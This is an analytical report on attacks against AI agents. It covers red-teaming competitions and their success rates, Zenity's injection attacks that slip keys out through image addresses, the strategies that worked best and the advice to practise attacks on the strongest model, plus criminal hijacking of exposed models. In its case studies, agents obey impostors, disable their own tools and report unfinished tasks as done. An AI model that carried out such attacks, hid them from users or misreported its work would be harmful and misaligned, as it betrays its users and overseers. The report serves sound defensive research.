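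Zenity has a commercial interest in AgentCore's security. On 2 December 2025, about three weeks before its first report to AWS, Zenity (2025) announced a product for securing AgentCore agents and described its relationship with the service as a partnership. But Unit 42, which also belongs to a company that sells security products, reported much the same problem in April 2026. It found that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with broad permissions across a customer's whole account. Unit 42 named the problem "Agent God Mode" and concluded that AWS had put easy setup ahead of least privilege. The conclusion is hard to dismiss as marketing because two teams reached it separately.

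No real victim of the AgentCore attack is known. Zenity demonstrated it on an agent that its researchers had built, and its announcement names no affected customer. Attackers did have some opportunity, though, because Unit 42 made the broad permissions public in April and they were still in place when Zenity checked in June.

Other flaws in platforms that run agents were similar. In July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers needed only one editing permission on Google's AI platform to create a rogue agent. One compromised agent there could take over all the others in the same project. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described two more flaws, in the software kit that developers use to build AgentCore agents. The flaws could let an attacker run commands in an agent's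 sandbox and reach AWS credentials from there.

### Would a better model have helped?

A model that never fell for a trick would not have protected Langflow, because the attackers sent their requests straight to the server without going through a model. Such a model would have stopped the attack Zenity demonstrated by refusing to hand over the credentials. But the role's broad permissions would still have been available to anyone who got the credentials another way, such as through an ordinary bug in one of the agent's tools.

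In the Langflow case, real attackers tried to steal keys, although the ones they got were fake. Their behaviour shows that outsiders will attack an agent platform within days, and it shows what they take first. Zenity's work shows how far an attacker could have got on AgentCore, but not whether anyone tried.

Much of the difference in danger came from when the details were published. Langflow's advisory appeared four weeks before a repaired release, so attackers could study the flaw before owners could fix it by updating. Zenity published its findings only after AWS had reduced the role's permissions. AWS could also change the default centrally, while each Langflow owner had to install the new version. But the new default may not change roles that customers already have in their accounts, so owners of older agents still need to check what theirs allow.

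### Zenity's attacks on corporate assistants in 2025

Zenity had shown a year earlier that attackers could also reach company data through the assistants that employees use. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, its co-founder Michael Bargury and the researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer. According to Zenity (2025), the products they hijacked included ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and the coding agent Cursor.

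eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* explains one of the attacks on ChatGPT. An employee uploads a document and asks for a summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to search the employee's connected Google Drive for keys, and ChatGPT does so. It then has to get the keys out to the attacker, which it does by including them in the web address of an image. When the employee's screen loads the image, the address, with the keys in it, goes to the attacker's server.

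Zenity called these "0click" attacks, meaning they needed no action from the user. In this example the employee had to upload the attacker's file, so the term means that the victim does nothing beyond ordinary work. That is still worrying because people often upload documents from outside their company. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* presents the attacks as working from start to finish, but these too were demonstrations.

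Bargury distinguishes between two kinds of defence, and the distinction also applies to AgentCore. The first kind only makes the model less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions, for instance by training it to refuse suspicious requests. Bargury calls these defences "an imaginary boundary", according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. The second kind makes an action technically impossible. Microsoft blocked image addresses in Copilot, for example, and OpenAI made ChatGPT check addresses before using them. These measures can reliably stop particular attacks, but they also remove features that customers want, and Zenity observed that vendors often loosen them when competitors offer more.

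## Public attack competitions: how often agents fail under sustained attack

The organisers of a public competition can calculate how often attacks succeed because they also record failed attacks, which most published demonstrations leave out. The security firm Gray Swan AI has run two large competitions for attacking AI agents. The first took place in spring 2025, and the results of the second came out in March 2026.

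### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants had to make it break a particular rule. In one, they had to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. AI judges scored the attempts, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to human experts.

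More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model. The rates depended heavily on how the attack reached the agent:

| What the agent did | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| adopted a goal that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | not given |
| produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
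| all of these | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often at making an agent do something forbidden. One likely reason is that developers have spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users, whereas text returned by a tool looks like part of the task. But contestants could choose which route to use, and the mix of scenarios differed, so the two success rates don't come from the same set of attacks. Some of the direct attacks also had little to do with hijacking. For example, a contestant who persuades an agent to write a scam is misusing it as its user, rather than turning someone else's agent against them.

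After the competition, the researchers also replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, choosing up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. One query broke a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and about ten queries broke most models in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked against at least one model, and it had taken 1.8 million attempts to produce them, so the result doesn't show how many queries an attacker starting from scratch would need.

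The result still matters because attackers share what works, so a newcomer can start from somebody else's collection. The attacks also worked on models they weren't made for. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, and they failed in much the same way.

### The indirect injection competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran the second competition, which dropped direct attacks. Contestants could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The final rates exclude the opening round, which had four of the 41 scenarios.

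Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 of the remaining scenarios and Opus in 13. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the rest, and larger Claude models did better than smaller ones (attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5). Across companies, though, more capable models weren't reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar scores on a difficult science exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability, and the results of the 2025 competition also suggested this.

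Success rates also varied with the kind of work the agent did. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools through text, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini was an exception, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen.

No single strategy seems to have worked far better than the rest. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, text made to look like the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Its success fits what Ye and colleagues found about models judging text by how it sounds. The next two most successful strategies used pressure, such as promises of reward and threats of punishment.

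### Hiding the attack from the user

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked for the action, and a language model then scored the answer from 0 to 10 on several criteria, always including concealment. The answer had to score above 7 on each.

This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, giving the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the second figure was 24%, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. For some attacks, the rate of harmful actions is more useful than the published rate. If an agent sends money to a stranger, the user is better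 off learning about it from the agent's summary, but the transfer has still happened.

Among the Claude models, those that gave in less often were also more likely to reveal the attack when they did give in. That pattern didn't hold for other companies' models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave in less often than Nova 1 Premier, but when it did, its answers passed the second check more often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resisting an attack and revealing one are at least partly separate abilities, so a developer could improve one without the other.

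### What counts as an attempt

Contestants in the second competition could try an attack, see how the agent reacted, and adjust it as often as they liked. Each try counted as an attempt. When contestants thought they had succeeded, they asked for a verdict, which counted as a submission. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate per attempt, which is better for estimating how much work an attack takes. The rate per submission depends on how well contestants judge their own results. A cautious contestant who submits only certain wins would have a high rate even against a very strong model. The rate per attempt has a smaller flaw because it counts successes that nobody submitted as failures.

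The 2025 results are also easy to misread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The paper divides by user sessions, and a session can probably contain several attempts. Per attempt, the success rates in the two competitions are almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.2%. Comparing the 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 with the 0.5% to 8.5% in the second competition could therefore mislead readers into thinking that agents had become several times safer. Even the per-attempt rates are little evidence about progress, since the second competition used newer models, excluded direct attacks and usually required concealment.

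### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try again, so even at a rate of 0.5%, the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of tries. As in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's browser agent, if each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success rate per try | Chance after 10 tries | Chance after 100 tries | Tries needed to pass 50% |
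|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| 3.2% (all models together) | 28% | 96% | 22 |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | 8 |

By these figures, an attacker had to work about 17 times as hard against the best model as against the worst. That difference matters a lot to someone writing each attack by hand, but much less to someone who has a program to write them.

As with the browser tests, the formula is a simplification, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent has two tasks, and attacks never work on the first but work 1% of the time on the second, for an average of 0.5%. After 139 tries at each, the attacker has no chance of having succeeded on the first task and a 75% chance on the second. The average is 38%, but the formula gives 50% when applied to the 0.5% average. The true average can't exceed 50%, however long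 the attacker continues.

The competition data show this effect. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, contestants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Attempts weren't spread evenly, which explains part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break.

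A clearer example comes from a later test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to pass 78.6%. The other 192 added little, presumably because they were spent on tasks where the attacks didn't work.

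Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Throughout the second competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants didn't run out of ideas. Against several models, successes rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a good method and reused it.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for an attack can send the same email to many agents. If the agents have a 0.5% failure rate, an email sent to 1,000 of them would fool five on average, whether or not the failures are independent. The number fooled would probably vary widely from one email to another, because the same email will tend to fool many copies of a model or none.

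### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more to see how well attacks transfer from one model to another. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 researchers had seen the same asymmetry, which suggests that attacks on weak models exploit faults that better training has since removed, while the few attacks that beat a strong model exploit something most models share.

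An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would do well to practise on the strongest one, since an attack that beats it will probably work on the rest. A long list of failed attacks gives a developer little reassurance if most of them were developed against weaker models.

Some attacks also worked on different tasks with hardly any changes. The most versatile was a template that presented the situation as a simulation. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one contestant submitted every version. A few skilled people strongly influenced the results, so a competition with different entrants might have produced noticeably different attack success rates.

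Attacks that had succeeded once didn't always work when replayed against the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a second run was 50% or a little more. A single failed replay therefore doesn't prove that a developer has fixed the vulnerability.

### Why the setting was more permissive than real life

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants knew in advance what the agent was doing and which action to trigger. Outside a competition, someone who wants an assistant to hide an email must first learn how the system labels that email and the name of the tool for marking it.

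However, the bound applies only to single-turn attacks. Each contestant could put text in one fixed place, and the agent then took one turn. Real attackers can send a second email that builds on the agent's reply to the first, but the competition did not include such attacks.

They also turned off "thinking" (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer) for most of the models, although people often leave it on. This may have made some of them look more vulnerable. When the researchers replayed attacks against Kimi K2 in both modes, the attacks succeeded 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. In 2025, the benefit had been small for one Claude model and negligible for OpenAI's o3-mini.

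### *Agents of Chaos*

Both competitions used simulated tools and tasks with a clear end. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when agents run for days and people can talk to them at any time. They ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own isolated rented server with its own storage, and gave them access to Discord and email accounts. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

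The results are eleven case studies, with no success rates. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave out private information, accepted an impostor as their owner, and passed unsafe habits to each other. Someone told one agent a secret by email and then asked the agent to delete the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program, which left it unable to read any mail and did not reliably delete the secret. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

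OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, objected that the researchers had switched the guardrails off in this two-week trial. The set-up supports his objection, because the agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions, and nothing limited their use of tools. But many OpenClaw users ran it with similarly few restrictions. Better restrictions on commands also would not have enabled an agent to verify whether the person giving it orders on Discord was its owner.

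That problem of identity accounts for most of the failures. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, classed seven of the eleven cases as failures to check who was asking or what that person was allowed to do. In two others, agents used up resources, and the last two fitted neither group. Kodathala then built eight attacks from the cases and tried them on 15 models. The best model refused all of them, the worst refused 38%, and the most expensive refused only half. The paper also presents its own system for checking identities, and eight attacks is a small test, but readers can easily check the classification against the case studies.

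Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed. In one, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. In another, two agents discussed a suspicious request for their configuration files. This kind of study can't measure how common such refusals are, because the researchers were looking for new kinds of failure and needed only one example of each.

### An agent that kept its secret

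In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw agent called Fiu and try to make it reveal secrets from a file it held. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days. They posed as administrators, auditors and Fiu's own future self, and several tried other languages, but none got the secrets. By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, still without a leak (Willison, 2026).

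Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Its only special protection was about fifteen lines of instructions telling it never to reveal the secrets, change its own files, run commands or send data out in response to an email.

If all 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.05% would have given a 95% chance of at least one leak. At the 0.5% rate attackers achieved against Opus 4.5 in the indirect injection competition, there would have been about 30 leaks. Either the newer model was far better or Fiu had an easier job, and the easier job seems to explain much of the difference.

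Fiu had a single, clearly identified secret to protect. In the Gray Swan scenarios, the harmful action resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read, and no instruction specifically warned against it. Fiu also received a suspiciously large number of emails. After about 500, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise and began to skip messages that looked like attacks, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most people would have no use for an assistant that skipped so much mail.

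The attackers were at a disadvantage as well. Most sent a single message. Irarrázaval (cucho, 2026) explained on the contest's page that the public log showed who had written and when, but not what they wrote, so entrants couldn't learn from each other as they could at Gray Swan. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending twenty variations at once.

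(An earlier email contest, for which Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) gives the results, had a different purpose, since each level tested a particular defence.)

Automated attackers have done much better against OpenClaw than Fiu's correspondents did. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), published in October, reports success rates between 53% and 87% at planting lasting instructions in the files that OpenClaw gives its model at every turn. The tests covered four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks on another of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 63% to 73% of cases, compared with 1.0% of attempts in the indirect injection competition. But an attack in these tests only had to get the instructions into the file, which is easier than causing harm and hiding it.

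The same tests show that an attack's success depends heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.4, the attack on the agent's instruction file worked in 70% of cases in OpenClaw but 6.7% in another of the agent programs. Each figure is based on only 30 cases, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A buyer therefore can't judge an agent's security from its model's injection score alone.

### The newest models

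Every model in the indirect injection competition dates from 2025. Gray Swan has held further rounds since then and turned the results into a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that it can run on any new model. Anthropic publishes its scores in system cards, the long reports on testing that come out with each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

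| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The tries came from a pool of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models, much as the 2025 researchers replayed attacks from their own collection. Ten tries were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario in the 2025 study, but now break these models less than 5% of the time. The scenarios are different and the 2025 set included direct attacks, so the two results don't give an exact measure of the improvement. But the drop is so large that most of it is surely real.

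Anthropic reports scores only for models that contestants did not get to attack in the competitions, because attacks made for a particular model work better on it. This makes the newer models look more robust, but probably only slightly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had the same advantage in 2025 and it didn't help them much.

Other details make the scores harder to interpret. Anthropic requires outside testers to keep its filters against dangerous requests switched on, and in some scenarios the hacking filter passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is realistic, because the same happens for users, but Fable 5.1's score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's responses. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, so the finished products should be somewhat safer than the table suggests. Most of the successful attacks on Fable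 5.1 were in tasks where it operated a screen.

The benchmark also keeps changing. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 with 15 tries, and by September the rate for the same model was 4.8%. In between, Gray Swan's collection changed, and Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Better attacks also made an unchanged model look worse on Anthropic's browser test. In June, Anthropic called the result for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, the best so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Three months later, Fable 5 had the worst score of the three models in the table.

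Anthropic's own coding tests are also hard to compare over time. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one such test. Four months later Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Fable 5, gave attack success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5 against an attacker that adapted to the model. The rise from zero is more likely due to a better attacker than to Opus 4.8 being easier to trick than Opus 4.6. Only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same test, so only their rates can usefully be compared.

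Opus 4.6's results in a single month varied so much between tests that a buyer can learn little from any one score. It resisted every attack in that coding test and kept Fiu's secret from more than a thousand people. But when it operated a screen and an attacker had 200 tries, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

Google's models have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants had attacked only the older of the two, which biases the comparison slightly against it. But at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without them its rate would still be at least 36%.

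Indirect evidence suggests further progress in the Gemini 4 generation. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security to companies that use AI and is advertising its own benchmark, but the claim also reflects well on Google, because it implies that attacks in every other known benchmark had failed.

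OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the more resistant models in the indirect injection competition. In February, VentureBeat reported that only Anthropic had published rates broken down by type of task and number of attempts, and that OpenAI had published no equivalent. Gray Swan's benchmark covers other companies' models, but Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests them through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. A small difference between two companies' scores could therefore come from the safeguards rather than the models. The scores for Fable 5.1 are already one model behind, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the new model's system card has a separate section on prompt injection.

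## Real attackers: how much prompt injection is used for crime

Contestants in a red-teaming competition win prizes for tricking an agent, but criminals have to make money from the trick in some other way, and can switch to a method that pays better. So agents may be easy to fool in competitions even if few criminals try to fool them.

Four groups have counted prompt injection attempts outside the laboratory. Google searched public web pages and published the results in April 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search and sorts the results by purpose. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email, and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* gives figures for prompts that the security company Check Point observed.

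| Observer | What it counted | Serious attempts | Known to have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | injections in a web archive that adds 2–3 billion pages a month | "a small number" aimed at stealing data, others at deleting files; no totals | none reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections, most of them from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses | 13 aimed at extracting data, 157 containing harmful commands | no real case; up to 8% in the researchers' own tests |
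| Microsoft | 50 promotional prompts found in 60 days | none from criminals; all came from 31 real companies | no count given |
| Check Point Research | the share of prompts that its filters flagged | not given | not given |

### Planted text on web pages

Both web searches used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Google's researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to assess whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

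Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some promoted the website's business, and others were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. The attempts to steal data were crude, and the one Google published was a website author's experiment. Google thought the instructions to delete a user's files were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing methods that researchers had published in 2025.

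Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without totals, the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025 and found prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections they found, so most people were copying existing ones.

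Most of these people were defending or advertising something. Website operators themselves had written 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. More than half of the injections in the full collection were instructions for models to produce garbage, and thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, or to reveal which visitors were bots. Another 48 were meant to promote a job applicant to hiring software. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were requests for the agent's standing instructions and only four were requests for secrets.

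The researchers also ran 5,200 trials to test how 13 models respond to such text when summarising a page. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss a carefully worded attack. They also didn't cover email or shared documents, where someone attacking a particular company would be more likely to plant text. But unlike incident records, they don't depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks, so they are better evidence that few criminals were attacking agents through ordinary web pages.

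The security company Forcepoint found ten verified cases of prompt injection aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys, according to Check Point Research. Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* describes a website that Unit 42 found in December 2025, which used 24 injection techniques at once to try to get past AI systems that screen advertisements.

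### Advertising in an assistant's memory

The companies in Microsoft's study put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may recommend the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

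The 31 companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, so the method costs almost nothing. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft doesn't say how many users clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction.

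This is prompt injection, even though the senders are ordinary businesses doing marketing. HiddenLayer and Zenity built demonstrations to show that planted instructions can persist between sessions, while these businesses were already trying it on the public. The businesses also had less to lose than a criminal would. They can put the button on every page and benefit even if it works only occasionally, and they don't have to move stolen money.

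### Check Point's rising detections

The rate at which Check Point Research detected long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%, while the rate for short ones hardly changed. Long prompts often contain web pages, documents or the output of other tools, where attackers place indirect injections. Check Point therefore thinks indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

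That is plausible, but a detection only means that a filter judged some text malicious. A company testing its own agent could set off the filter, and so could an agent reading an article about prompt injection, like those that filled Google's first results. The rate could also rise because Check Point's customers or filters changed. Since Check Point sells protection against these attacks, it would help to know what happened after the detections.

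Many of the attempts may also be probes. In *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (January 2026), Salivio reported that Check Point had mostly seen attackers trying to extract an agent's internal instructions, get around its safety controls or exploit its tools. An attacker who obtains the instructions can use them in a later attack but hasn't yet taken any money or customer data.

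### Tools made by criminals

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 13 August that criminals are developing indirect injection tools against AI agents. This suggests more serious interest than in April, when Google had mostly found individual website owners experimenting. A ready-made tool would let people attack agents without understanding how they work.

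But criminals also buy tools that don't work well. According to Check Point Research, demand for chatbots built for crime rose and then fell over the past year as buyers found them technically weak. A breach of WormGPT, the best known of these chatbots, exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers.

Criminal forums also sell instruction files for coding agents. These files can be mistaken for the kind of tools Underhill describes, but buyers add them to their own agents so that the agents will help with hacking. The files exploit the same weakness as the malicious project files in the Antigravity case, but they aren't used to attack anyone else's agent.

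Some malware targets other people's AI agents. Check Point Research describes GlassWorm, a self-spreading program, or worm, that hides in extensions for developers. It copied itself into add-on packages for AI agents in more than 150 code repositories. Another worm installed itself permanently in Claude Code and other coding tools as it spread between machines. Worms like these increasingly steal the keys to AI services, and they do it with ordinary malicious code.

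### Taking over exposed models

Running a large model is expensive, so some attackers use models that other people pay for. They either look for a model server that accepts requests from anyone or steal the key to a company's account with a model provider. Security companies call this "LLMjacking".

In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine, according to the security company F5. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports that a decoy Ollama server received more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns behind these sessions was systematically listing exposed models.

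In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught an automated system that used unprotected AI models to plan break-ins. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the attackers mistook Symantec's decoy for one of these models and sent it their complete working instructions. They instructed the model to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

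The attackers' request listed about 74 tools the model could use for this work. It also included text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing, partly by presenting key theft as normal software development. The attackers were looking for servers that had been left open, so they didn't need to trick a model to get access.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes the system as designed to run a whole attack without human help. Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out, so the case doesn't show how well the system works with a real model. A day later, the decoy also recorded a request from another address to unpack a mining program. Markovic names no victims.

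The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, compared with seven for Pillar's OpenClaw decoy and six for Sysdig's Langflow decoys. One operator can use many addresses, but this activity looks much more widespread.

### Confirmed losses

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 3 November 2026) reports on hijacking cases that Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company, Mandiant, investigated. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the total at up to $1 million for some organisations. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology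 and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

The attackers got in with stolen credentials and hijacked sessions. Developers often leave such credentials in configuration files that anyone can download. Check Point Research describes one campaign that took logins for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers from more than 30,000 exposed files. The campaign stole more logins for AI services than for any other kind of service, and criminals resell access to these accounts.

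In these cases, attackers compromised the accounts that pay for models. The victims' agents did not cause the losses, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have reduced them. The losses are unusually easy to confirm because the provider bills the victim for them.

A hijacked agent that can move money or change accounts could cause a different kind of loss. Customer-support agents are an obvious target because they often have access to customer records and internal systems. Khodayari and colleagues found that most of the attempts to extract data or run commands were aimed at these agents.

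F5 describes a flaw of this kind in the software of ServiceNow, which many companies use to run their support desks. An outsider could pose as an administrator, start an AI agent with administrator rights and have it create accounts for later use. The attacker could have kept access this way without tricking the model, because the agent would have treated the instructions as an administrator's. ServiceNow fixed the flaw in October 2025 and removed the agent from its standard installation.

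### Are real incidents rare?

The LLMjacking cases support the view of Pustozerova and colleagues that few prompt injection incidents have been documented because phishing and stolen passwords are cheaper for attackers than prompt injection. In these cases, criminals who wanted to profit from companies' AI systems stole logins, and some of the thefts cost the victims six-figure sums in a day.

A report by the security company Sophos (2026) offers weaker support for the same conclusion, since it is mainly about how criminals use AI and only indirectly about how they attack other people's agents. It found that AI was helping attackers do familiar things faster, and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack was "limited rather than absent".

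However, Pustozerova and colleagues base their argument about cost on studies from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents. They also compare phishing with sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model, which take expertise and computing time, but hiding a sentence in an email takes neither. It is harder to find out which companies have an agent worth hijacking and what it can do. Phishing has an advantage here because almost every company has employees who open email, but that advantage will shrink as agents become more common and more alike.

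Hijackings may also go unnoticed. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves point out that the text that misled an agent may exist only while the agent is working. If the software doesn't save it, an investigator sees a series of permitted actions with no apparent cause. A hijacked agent may be able to alter its own logs as well.

Slow attacks are especially hard to trace. In a demonstration by Check Point Research, an ordinary Discord user gradually filled an OpenClaw agent's memory with notes it trusted. The agent eventually ran a malicious "update" that it had refused before. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker could plant the first note more than six months before the agent acts on it. The Act doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls or changes to memory.

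The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems took effect in August 2026. The other requirements for those systems, including keeping logs, have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, a company may have to report an incident even though it wasn't required to keep the records that would explain it.

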